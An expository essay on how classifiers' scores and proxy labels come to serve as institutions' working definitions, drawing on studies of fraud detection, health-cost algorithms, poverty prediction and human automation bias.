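# How a deployed classifier's outputs become the working definition of what it detects

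## What a working definition is, and how a score can become one

A classifier is a procedure, now usually a statistical model trained on past cases, that assigns new cases to categories. Benefit agencies use classifiers to look for fraudulent claims, banks to identify applicants who may not repay, and social media companies to find abusive posts. The category is normally defined before the classifier is built. A statute defines fraud, for example, and the agency uses the classifier's output as evidence of it. But staff may come to treat the output as settling whether a claim is fraudulent, and may write rules and compile official statistics on that basis, even though the statute's wording has not changed.

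The written definition of a category is its wording in a law, policy or manual. The working definition, or operative definition, is the test that decides in practice whether an institution treats a case as belonging to the category. Definition drift occurs when the working definition changes but the written one does not.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers first produce a score, a number that ranks cases by how likely they are to belong to the category. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the system flags every case that scores above it. A higher threshold flags fewer cases and usually fewer innocent people, but it also misses more real cases. Data alone can't determine the right threshold, because the choice depends on which mistakes the institution would rather make.

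A hypothetical benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year. If people who know the law carefully reviewed every claim, they would find 300 fraudulent ones. The office's model flags 500 claims, and 150 of those are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent on careful review | Honest on careful review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 9,350 | 9,500 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

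The 350 honest claims with a flag are false positives, and the 150 fraudulent claims without one are false negatives. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 150 out of 500, or 30%. Recall is the share of real cases that the model flags, which is 150 out of 300, or 50%. Accuracy is a poor guide when the category is rare. This model classifies 95% of claims correctly, but a model that never flagged a claim would classify 97% correctly.

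Whether 30% precision is good depends on what the office does with the flags. A random draw of 500 claims would contain about 15 fraudulent ones, and the model finds ten times as many. The flags are therefore a decent way to choose which files to open first, but an office that treated every flagged claim as fraudulent would be wrong about seven in ten of them.

Now suppose that reviewers are scarce, and the office sets up its case system to record "fraud" whenever the model flags a claim. The office will report 500 frauds, a rate of 5%, where careful review would have found 3%. Precision calculated from the office's records will be 100%, because all 500 flagged claims are recorded as frauds. Recall will also be 100%, because the 150 frauds that the model missed are no longer recorded as frauds. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but the two middle columns of the table depended on careful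 review, and without it the office has only the row totals.

### Manifest and operative concepts

A word's official meaning can differ from its use even when no computer is involved. Haslanger (2005), in *What Are We Talking About?*, gives the example of lateness at her son's school. Under the school district's rule, a pupil who arrives after the 8:25 bell is tardy, and in some districts a pupil who is tardy too often in a year risks suspension or expulsion. On Wednesdays, though, her son's teacher did not hand in the attendance sheet until after the first period, and marked anyone who had arrived by then as present. When they were running late, her son could assure her that nobody was ever tardy on a Wednesday. Haslanger calls the explicit, public idea the manifest concept and the one people actually practise the operative concept. These correspond closely to a written definition and a working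 definition.

Haslanger uses an example from MIT to examine whether a stated rule or regular practice defines a term. The rule allowed a student an "incomplete" for a course only after handing in 80% of the work. She supposes that professors often grant incompletes for less, each believing that colleagues generally follow the rule. Hard-nosed faculty could call the extra incompletes errors, a position she labels "strict standards". More accommodating colleagues could reply that an incomplete is whatever professors regularly grant, which she labels "priority of practice". Pointing to examples won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about which examples are mistakes.

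We can accept that practice determines what counts as an incomplete. It is much harder to accept this for fraud, because the 350 honest claimants would then have committed fraud just because an office recorded that they had. But the office's practice still determines whether they lose their money, so an account of the office needs both concepts. The MIT example also suggests how a working definition can change without anyone noticing, as each professor departs from the rule a little and assumes that the others still follow it.

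### Constructs and the procedures that measure them

In social science, a construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or dangerousness, and an operationalisation is the procedure someone chooses to measure it. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use income as a simple operationalisation of socioeconomic status. Income works tolerably for chief executives and baristas but fails for an artist with a large fortune and a small income. Fraud is also partly a construct, since it usually depends on what a claimant knew and intended.

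Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels, adapting a scheme from political science. The first is the background concept, the whole loose range of things people mean by a word. The second is the systematised concept, an explicit definition that ties the word to things one can observe. The third is the measurement instruments, which include classifiers, and the fourth is the measurements themselves. The scheme separates arguments about the concept, such as whether an honest slip on a form ought to count as fraud, from arguments about the instrument, such as whether the model distinguishes slips from lies. People with no technical training can join in the first kind. An office that copies the model's flags into its fraud records takes a position on both questions without having discussed them.

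According to Jacobs and Wallach, this happens when people treat measurements as "ground truth", the machine-learning term for labels assumed to be correct, as if they had obtained them directly and without error. The measurements end up "standing in for the constructs", and the assumptions behind them carry over unnoticed. In the claims office, this can happen without anyone deciding to redefine anything. A field that once held an investigator's finding now holds a flag under the same name, and the people who write next year's budget or rules read that field.

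Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, points out that what a thermometer measures is defined independently of the thermometer, whereas the meaning of a trained model's output comes from its training. Two models can pass the same predictive checks and still disagree systematically, which for an instrument is a sign that they are measuring different things. A second model in the claims office might also flag 500 claims and be right about 150, but those 150 could be cases of forged payslips, where the first model found undeclared partners. The two models would have identical precision and recall. If the office defines fraud as whatever the model flags, replacing one model with the other would change that definition, even though the test results stayed the same.

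### Bridgman's operationalism

Under one philosophical position, the claims office would be making no mistake. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had reached before, at which every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new measures, and it was not obvious what "pressure" meant where no instrument yet worked. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he concluded that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". He therefore held that length measured by metre stick and length measured by the travel time of light were, strictly, two concepts. He allowed them a common name because both methods gave the same numbers wherever both could be applied.

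The main objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), is that measurement covers only part of what people mean by a word. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out in 1972 that if the method defines the concept, the method is automatically valid, and there is no point in asking whether it measures the right thing. The 100% precision in the office's records, for example, follows from the way the office fills in the field, not from how well the model works. A model that flagged claims at random would have had the same precision.

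Another objection, from Carl Hempel, was that giving every procedure its own concept would multiply concepts without end. In the office, each retrained model and each new threshold would define a new kind of fraud, and comparing this year's total with last year's would make no sense. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

A milder practice survived. The historian Uljana Feest reads psychologists' operational definitions as only partial and provisional statements of which observations they would take as signs of the thing they were studying. An office can safely use definitions this way too, as long as people remember that they are partial and provisional. Equating a concept with one measure of it can also be deliberate. Mussgnug's *AI Operationalism* argues that doing so can serve a strategic purpose in machine-learning research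 on poverty. Few officials would defend Bridgman's formula if asked, but an office can still follow it in practice.

### What evidence can still overrule the output

Institutions have to stop arguing at some point, but a decision that ends an argument is not yet a definition. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this distinction in a passage of *The Concept of Law* (1961) that *Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a paper on judicial decisions, takes as its starting point. An umpire's ruling on the score is final, and the game goes on, but the ruling can still be wrong, because there is a scoring rule and anyone who knows it can point out the mistake. Hart then imagined a game whose only scoring rule is whatever the scorer chooses to apply. He called it "scorer's discretion" and said it would be a different game.

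You can tell whether a score has become an institution's working definition by what evidence the institution still accepts that the score is wrong. In some offices a payslip is enough, and any caseworker who reads the file can clear the claimant. Others may require a formal appeal or a court judgment. At the extreme, an institution accepts only a new run of the same model, and the score has become its working definition.

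"Accept" has to refer to what people do. A right of appeal printed on a letter counts for little if officials never change a record because of an appeal. Jacobs and Wallach retell a case from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low score from a model that infers a teacher's effectiveness from changes in pupils' test results. Her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought highly of her work. Jacobs and Wallach report that school districts dismissed teachers over such scores despite evidence that the scores might be inaccurate.

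An outsider can investigate this question without knowing what anyone was thinking or how many frauds there really are. They need records of who overturned a flag and on what grounds. A low reversal rate may mean that the model is good or that hardly anyone complained, so the informative cases are those in which somebody produced evidence against the flag.

### Model error, concept drift and definition drift

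Model errors alone don't change the working definition. Suppose the model flags an honest claimant, she sends in her bank statements, and the office clears her. This could happen 350 times a year without changing what the office considers fraud. But even a model with 95% precision can already be the working definition if nobody will listen to the 5% of flagged claimants who are honest.

In machine learning, concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a case's features and its correct label, though many authors use the term more widely. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) treats each case as features *X* and a label *y*, drawn at time *t* from a probability distribution *p*ₜ(*X*, *y*), and defines drift as any difference in that distribution between two times. A change in *p*(*y*|*X*), the probability of a label given the features,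 is "real" drift. A change in the features alone is usually called virtual drift, which *CaDrift* (2026) illustrates with cars in different weather, since the weather doesn't change what counts as a car. In the claims office, real drift would occur if fraudsters switched from inventing dependants to using stolen identities, so that the old warning signs no longer indicated fraud. Careful review would show precision falling, and the office would retrain the model.

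Precision also depends on how common the category is, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) stresses, so it can change while the classifier stays the same. If the number of fraudulent claims doubled to 600 and the model still flagged the same share of fraudulent claims and the same share of honest ones, it would flag about 300 fraudulent claims and 339 honest ones. Precision would rise from 30% to 47%, even though neither the model nor anybody's definition of fraud had changed.

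With definition drift, the same facts get a different verdict. Two years ago, a claimant who reported a new job three weeks late was recorded as having made a mistake. Today an identical claimant is recorded as a fraudster because the model flags late reports, although the statute hasn't changed. Like real concept drift, this is a change in *p*(*y*|*X*), so the two look the same in a table of features and labels. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) partly distinguishes them. In a test where two groups of cases swapped class labels while their features stayed the same, its method correctly identified a relabelling and ruled out a shift in the data. But labels can change because the world changed or because people began applying them differently, and someone has to reread the cases against the written definition to find out which.

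Automatic monitoring is weakest where the classifier's outputs have most fully replaced the original definition. Detecting real drift typically requires labelled cases, and if those labels are the model's own flags, they will match its outputs perfectly no matter what changes in the world.

Not every change in a working definition is a fault, since the written definition may be the one that needs correcting. Haslanger imagines a community in which many people think that evergreens are plants with needles, while those who work with plants also apply the word to hollies and rhododendrons. The plant workers' usage picks out a worthwhile category, and the official idea is too narrow. Likewise, a classifier might draw attention to a scheme that reviewers had been approving, and the office might decide, or ask the legislature to decide, that it counts as fraud from now on. This differs from drift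 because someone with the authority to change the definition does so openly, with a date and reasons that others can dispute. The new definition also remains separate from the score, so a claimant with the right papers can use it to show that a flag is wrong.

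## Choosing a recorded outcome to stand for the category

To train the claims office's model, developers needed a set of past claims already marked as fraudulent or honest. A statute doesn't supply one, so they had to build it from records the office kept for other purposes. As a result, the meaning of "fraud" could change before the model scored any claims.

### From the statute to the screen

Suppose the statute defines fraud as knowingly making a false statement to get a benefit. The office has no record of what claimants knew, but it has years of repayment orders, which it issues whenever an investigation finds that it has overpaid someone. The developers train the model to predict these orders. A manager picks a threshold, and caseworkers see the words "high fraud risk" for scores above it.

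| Step | In the claims office | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Knowingly making a false statement to get a benefit | Nothing yet |
| Available records | Files on claims that somebody investigated | Fraud that nobody looked for |
| Proxy label | The office ordered a repayment | Whether the claimant knew the statement was false |
| Threshold | Flag every score above a chosen number | The difference between a borderline score and a very high one |
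| Name on the screen | "High fraud risk" | The fact that the model predicts repayment orders |

Claimants who misread a form get repayment orders, as do claimants who lie, so the model learns to find both. A caseworker who knew this could allow for it, but the screen doesn't show anything about repayment orders.

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives an example from lending, where "creditworthiness" becomes the probability of missing a loan payment. A borrower who misses a payment while in hospital then gets the same label as one who never meant to repay. Developers also choose whose cases to predict. A school district predicting who will fail to graduate could score pupils in seventh, ninth or eleventh grade, but scoring in eleventh leaves out everyone who dropped out in tenth. Where no usable record exists, an institution can pay people to label cases, though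 the instructions it gives them may differ from the published definition, as happened with Perspective, Google's tool for scoring abusive comments.

### How a project team settles on a target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes one such choice, which one of the two researchers observed while working as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company for six months in 2017. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

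The company's staff disagreed about what made a good lead. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the person. Because dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

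Defining a good lead by the chance of approval required records of past approvals, but few dealers shared theirs, so the team turned to credit scores. CarCorp couldn't legally obtain exact scores without each person's consent, but it had approximate ranges for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads. These ranges were awkward to use as labels because they came from different suppliers and overlapped. Business analysts then suggested using a single threshold of 500, since according to market analysis and trade wisdom, a score above that greatly improved someone's chance of approval. The team adopted this threshold and defined a good lead as a person with a credit score above 500.

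Every substitution had a sensible reason, but the last one could have changed who got a loan. Under the matching plan, someone with a score of 480 might have reached a dealer who had financed similar people before. Under the cut-off, she might never have reached any dealer. Passi and Barocas point out that the team never discussed which plan was fairer. They don't conclude that matching was, since it would also have reproduced any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. Missing data and the price of buying more influenced the choice of target much more than anyone's view of what borrowers were owed.

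Near the cut-off, the model did little better than chance, and the company halted the project. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another, not how hard it is to define a good lead. The team had come to understand its goal in terms of the proxy, even though no system had been deployed. This is one project at one company, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects there.

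Developers often see the problem. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they chose targets. One had asked former teachers to explain the grades on student essays. Another had revised the definitions of animal diseases with a vet over 20 to 30 rounds. A third dropped a model for coeliac disease after realising that only patients who had already looked ill to their doctors had test results, whereas the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic.

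But the interviewees were more willing to compromise on validity, meaning whether the label captures the intended concept, than on accuracy. One would go ahead with a project only if the model reached an AUC of 0.7, which means it ranks a random real case above a random non-case 70% of the time. Validity has no single number for which to set a minimum. Another participant, who was predicting complications of diabetes, found heart disease hard to predict and switched to kidney function, which was closely tied to the blood measurements already in the data. The project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and the participant would have been stricter in a clinic. Still, holding firm on accuracy while compromising on validity will tend to push teams towards whatever is easiest to predict. Guerdan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, so the interviews can't show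 how common these choices are.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

The best-known example of a badly chosen label comes from a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

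In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above that threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

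The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in medical care as reasons for the gap. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients.

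To isolate the effect of the label, they trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
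| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones, and a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. Doctors' discretion made little difference. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn them at random from each band of scores, a gap that chance could easily explain.

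Routine testing would not have exposed the problem, because developers usually test a model against the same kind of label it learned from. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls this the "label-matching" conception of accuracy. The Society of Actuaries' industry comparison of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, had the same flaw because it scored them on how well they predicted cost. Predicting cost had some justification, since the programme was partly meant to save money. But the programme's written purpose was to help people with complex needs, and for anyone above the 97th percentile, the working test of those needs was expected cost.

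The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined cost and health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the manufacturer and the researchers began work on a version for release. The algorithm was Impact Pro, a UnitedHealth Group product. Government Technology reported that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company, calling on it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) advised developers to write down the ideal target before working with any data.

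In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) questioned the common advice to give a model every available input, because extra inputs can do harm when the label is a poor proxy. Suppose a model predicts patients' costs as a stand-in for their need. If, among patients with the same existing inputs, a higher value of a new input goes with higher cost but equal or lower need, adding that input will improve predictions of cost and worsen predictions of need. They proved this for squared error when the new input enters the model linearly, and their main example is arrests as a label for crime. They also trained two models to predict cost on a synthetic version of the hospital data. A model with 128 inputs describing current health found more high-need patients, at every programme size, than one with 150 inputs that included past spending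 and demographics.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for catching a bad label early. Using 1,024 patient records, the method identified the least biased of the three outcomes. It can find a better outcome only if someone has recorded one.

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, warn of "descriptor sedimentation", in which a label chosen for convenience becomes established in a data system and later users take it for a natural fact. They want ethics committees and journals to ask, each time researchers reuse data, whether its labels still represent what the new study says they do.

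### Predicting "poverty" from phone records

Cost was at least somewhat related to the care programme's purpose. Mussgnug examines a field in which researchers often chose a target mainly for convenience, then gave it the name of what policymakers cared about.

Poverty surveys are expensive, and in many countries they are years apart. Researchers have tried to fill the gaps by training models on satellite images or mobile phone records. In the founding paper, published in 2015, Joshua Blumenstock and two co-authors used the call records of nearly every mobile subscriber in Rwanda. They phoned about 900 subscribers and asked them a few questions about what they owned. They combined the answers into a wealth index by principal component analysis, which finds the weighting that captures the most variation between respondents. The index imitated one from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS),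 a large American-run survey programme. The researchers then trained a model to predict the index from calling patterns. Across districts, its estimates had a correlation of 0.916 with the DHS figures.

The paper's title and text described the task as predicting poverty. The paper mentioned the construction of a wealth index once and did not discuss whether it was a good measure of deprivation in Rwanda. The DHS index has since become the field's usual target, although Mussgnug finds that development agencies use it comparatively rarely. Its values aren't comparable between countries or over time, and its weights come from a statistical procedure instead of a judgement about what matters. It also counts televisions, cars and types of housing, which change slowly because a family that has just lost its income may still have them, whereas the selling point of these models is frequent updates.

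The index is popular because it is free, widely available and easy to predict. Satellites can detect signs of wealth much more readily than signs of consumption or income, so models predict assets more accurately. The same pressure led the diabetes project to switch from heart outcomes to kidney outcomes.

According to Mussgnug, calling the index "poverty" makes something easy to predict look like what governments need. Policymakers want to reduce poverty and the model predicts "poverty", so the model seems relevant without anyone having to show that the index suits the policy. The name also deflects criticism, because anyone who objects that poverty involves more than possessions seems to be talking about a different concept. The only question left is how accurately the model predicts the index. Some of these models have since been deployed, and governments used a few to target relief during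 the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Carelessness or purpose

A simpler explanation is that computer scientists don't know much about measurement. Jacobs and Wallach, among others, lean towards this view and recommend better training. Mussgnug accepts that ignorance plays a part and doesn't accuse anyone of plotting, but gives two reasons to think ignorance can't be the full explanation.

One piece of evidence is that the loose wording is most common where the target is a convenient index, and considerably rarer where researchers predict an established poverty measure. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mussgnug supports it with examples rather than a count of papers, and carelessness could produce the same pattern. A team that checks which measure policymakers use will probably also choose its words carefully.

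The other reason is better. Avoiding the confusion requires no expertise, because anyone can write "we predict the DHS wealth index" and leave open what the index reveals about poverty. Ignorance alone could explain the confusion only if many capable researchers couldn't tell a thing from a measurement of it. The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues make that harder to believe, at least about researchers with some training in the field they model.

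But people can know the difference between poverty and the index and still write "predicting poverty", because it is shorter and because the field's most famous paper did. Mussgnug answers a related excuse, that journals impose word limits, by pointing out that the long supplementary files rarely discuss the concept either. This rules out lack of space, but the wording could still be a habit. To show that it persists because it is useful, one could check whether papers that use the word "poverty" attract more interest from aid agencies than papers that name the index. Mussgnug doesn't rely on such a comparison, but argues convincingly that the name helps the research look relevant. It is plausible, but unproven, that the name persists for this reason.

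The remedy depends on the answer. A course on measurement would help researchers who had never thought about the distinction, but it would do much less for those who gain from blurring it. A journal or funder would have to require those researchers to use the exact name.

### Declaring the shortcut

Mussgnug would still allow such equations. In a new area of research, tying a term to one measurement for a while can help scientists get started, as it did for the psychologists Feest studied. Mussgnug suggests the idea of purity in moral psychology as a modern candidate. The case is weaker for poverty, because economists already have several carefully argued measures. In either case, the equation should be explicit, limited and provisional. In a 2017 paper, Neeti Pokhriyal and Damien Jacques made the equation explicit by stating that "poverty" meant the Global Multidimensional Poverty Index.

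People who read the paper can learn which recorded outcome the classifier predicts. A caseworker or nurse using the deployed system sees only the name on the screen, so that name has to describe the outcome, for example "predicted cost next year" instead of "health risk", or "likely repayment order" instead of "fraud risk".

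## How staff come to treat an alert or a match as the fact

A caseworker who opens a file marked "high fraud risk" can come to agree with the flag in two ways. She may defer to it, recording fraud because the flag is there and forty more files are waiting. Or she may have learned from earlier flags. After a year of seeing them on claimants who reported a new job late, she thinks of late reporting as fraud and would record it that way even on a file the model had never scored.

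The difference between deferring to a model and learning a new standard from it matters when the office tries to correct a bad model. If the office switches the model off, a caseworker who was deferring goes back to her old judgement, but one who has learned a new standard keeps applying it and may teach it to new colleagues. The office can't tell which has happened from its records, because they only show that a caseworker agreed with a flag. It can find out through blind review, in which people judge cases without seeing the score.

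### Deferring to the output

Psychologists call excessive deference to machines automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people with this bias discount information that contradicts automated outputs. They overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its advice when it is wrong. In the claims office, they would approve the 150 fraudulent claims that the model missed and penalise the 350 honest claimants it flagged. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

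Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, measured this with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue with dark and light cells, and had to call a sample positive if most of its cells were dark. (For half of the participants, the colours were reversed.) Some participants also saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, which was right for 50 of the 60 samples. In the other ten samples, only 40% of the cells were dark, and the recommendation wrongly called all ten positive.

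The mistake was easy to see. Among 169 psychology students, those working alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten samples, while those with the AI misclassified 2.21. People could follow the AI without thinking it infallible. In a later experiment with online volunteers, 58% of those who had used the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice.

Deference has a larger effect when the right answer is less clear. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, hired 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. Most of the work used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some annotators worked alone, and others saw a language model's suggested labels, which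 they could reject.

When annotators worked alone, 40% of the labels GPT-4 had suggested were also chosen by a majority of them. When they could see the suggestions, the share rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators did not work faster with the suggestions, but they felt more confident and reported understanding the task better.

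Unaided annotators applied one label, for people who based their vaccination decisions on data, to four excerpts. Annotators who saw the model's suggestions applied it to 19. A health department reading the second set of results would have thought a rare motive was common. The model also scored higher when it was measured against labels people had chosen after seeing its suggestions. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.79 against those labels and 0.47 against the unaided ones.

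The new labels were not necessarily worse. The annotators agreed only poorly to moderately when they worked alone, and some suggestions may have helped them notice things they had missed. All five agreed on 8% of the suggested labels without assistance, and on 38% when the interface highlighted the suggestions in advance. Institutions usually treat agreement between reviewers as a sign that their labels are reliable, but here it rose because all five had seen the same suggestions. The annotators were crowdworkers with no stake in the conversations, and Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might have resisted the suggestions more.

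### Learning a standard from many outputs

Vicente and Matute ran two further experiments in which they took the AI away to test whether people had learned anything from it. In one, with 199 online volunteers, participants misclassified 35% of the samples with 40% dark cells while they had the AI and 18% after it was gone, compared with 5% among people who had never had it. About half of the errors therefore disappeared with the recommendations, which suggests that participants had been deferring to them. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from something participants had learned from the AI.

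In the other experiment, with 197 volunteers, the error rate hardly fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% without it. Practice beforehand did not protect people. Those who began without the AI made errors on 7% of these samples, then on 37% once they worked with it.

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again after relying on the AI, or they may have learned a new criterion from it. Results from samples that were exactly half dark and half light give some support to the second explanation. Participants saw these samples only after the AI was removed, the instructions didn't cover them, and the AI had never labelled one. Even so, participants who had used the AI classified on average 2.91 out of five in the direction of its mistake, compared with 2.15 for the others.

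Vicente and colleagues later ran a similar test on 86 medical students, and *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) reinterprets the results. Working without assistance, students who had previously used the AI misclassified 26% of the samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 1% for students who had not. They put 76% of the evenly split samples in the category favoured by the AI's mistake, compared with 39% for the control group. But on the other samples, their error rate was about 0%, compared with 2% for the control group.

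A lower threshold could explain all three results. The instructions set the threshold between negative and positive at 50% dark cells, but the AI's recommendations were consistent with one between 30% and 40%. A student who adopted that lower threshold would wrongly call the 40% samples positive and would also call the evenly split ones positive. She would find the 60% samples easier because they would be further from the threshold. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat these figures as descriptive only, since the original significance tests counted each student's answers as if they came from different people.

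The averages from the experiment with 199 volunteers probably combine some people who adopted the AI's standard almost completely with many others who did not adopt it at all. If everyone who had used the AI had the same 18% chance of misclassifying each of the five samples in the last phase, their individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 0.17, but the actual figure was 0.31. In an office with the same split, colleagues would be applying different definitions of fraud.

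Becoming readier to give a particular answer can also look like an improvement in skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which medical students diagnosed cases with different kinds of AI support. Thirty of the later, unaided cases depended on a criterion that nobody had told the students about. Students who had received feedback on every earlier case got 56% of these right, while those who had received only AI advice got 48%. However, the correct answer to all 30 was "positive", so the first group may simply have become more willing to give that answer. On the 40 cases with known criteria, the first group did worse, at 74% against 78%, and the two groups' overall accuracy was about the same. An office that tested its caseworkers only on proven frauds would have the same problem, because a caseworker who had started calling every case fraud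 would score 100%.

There is less evidence of learning outside the laboratory. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believed the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and started using them.

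In a 2026 paper, Vicente and Matute tested whether a warning helps. In the first experiment, 175 students did the tissue task. Beforehand, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The table gives the students' error rates on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

| What students read beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI had gone |
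|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |

The warning about errors clearly reduced deference by the later part of the assisted phase. Its effect on learning is less certain. The right-hand column shows the same ordering, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the three groups classified the evenly split samples in much the same way. A more general warning worked in the second experiment. In the third, people who had both the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who had no AI. The students who had read nothing about accuracy followed the AI even though they had a fair idea of how often it was wrong. When asked afterwards, they put its error rate at 22%, and the true rate was 17%.

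### Standards that move without a classifier

A reviewer's standard can change even if she never sees a score. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a long series of dots ranging from very purple to very blue and asked whether each one was blue. As blue dots gradually became rarer, participants began calling dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Similarly, when clearly threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people started to judge neutral faces threatening and harmless proposals unethical. Neither warning participants about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it.

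If fraud became less common, the caseworkers in the claims office might start to see it in files they would once have passed. Someone comparing their decisions over five years could easily blame a model introduced during that time. Showing that the model caused the change requires a comparison with similar caseworkers who did not use it, as in the tissue experiments.

A model can also cause this effect by changing which files people see. In the claims office, a caseworker who moves from randomly selected claims to the flagged pile sees ten times as much fraud. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common, participants became less willing to call a dot blue, so this caseworker might become more lenient about doubtful files. That leniency would partly hide anything she had learned from the flags, because her decisions would reflect both.

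### Judges and screeners who overrode the score

Professionals often disregard scores. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The score estimated the chance that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Judges changed how they set bail, but the release rate rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits.

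The Kentucky judges evidently didn't learn a lasting new standard from the scores. Their old habits may have been a working definition of their own, so they weren't necessarily applying the law as written. Still, a score can have surprisingly little influence on people even when the law obliges them to consider it.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to miscalculate some scores, so the researchers could compare the displayed scores with the correct ones. Screeners changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, but they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a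 supervisor's approval to override it.

The screeners didn't know which scores were wrong, but they could read the allegations and look up the family's records, and they evidently still gave this information some weight. Judged by the evidence an institution accepts against a score, the score had not become the county's working definition of a child at risk.

Experience is more likely than access to other information to explain why the judges and screeners resisted bad advice. The students in the tissue experiments also had all the information they needed, in the picture directly below the recommendation, but they had learned their rule only minutes earlier and practiced on just 40 samples. Judges and screeners had made these decisions for years before the scores were introduced. If experience is the reason, the risk should grow as experienced staff retire and people who have never worked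 without the score replace them. Neither field study lasted long enough to test this.

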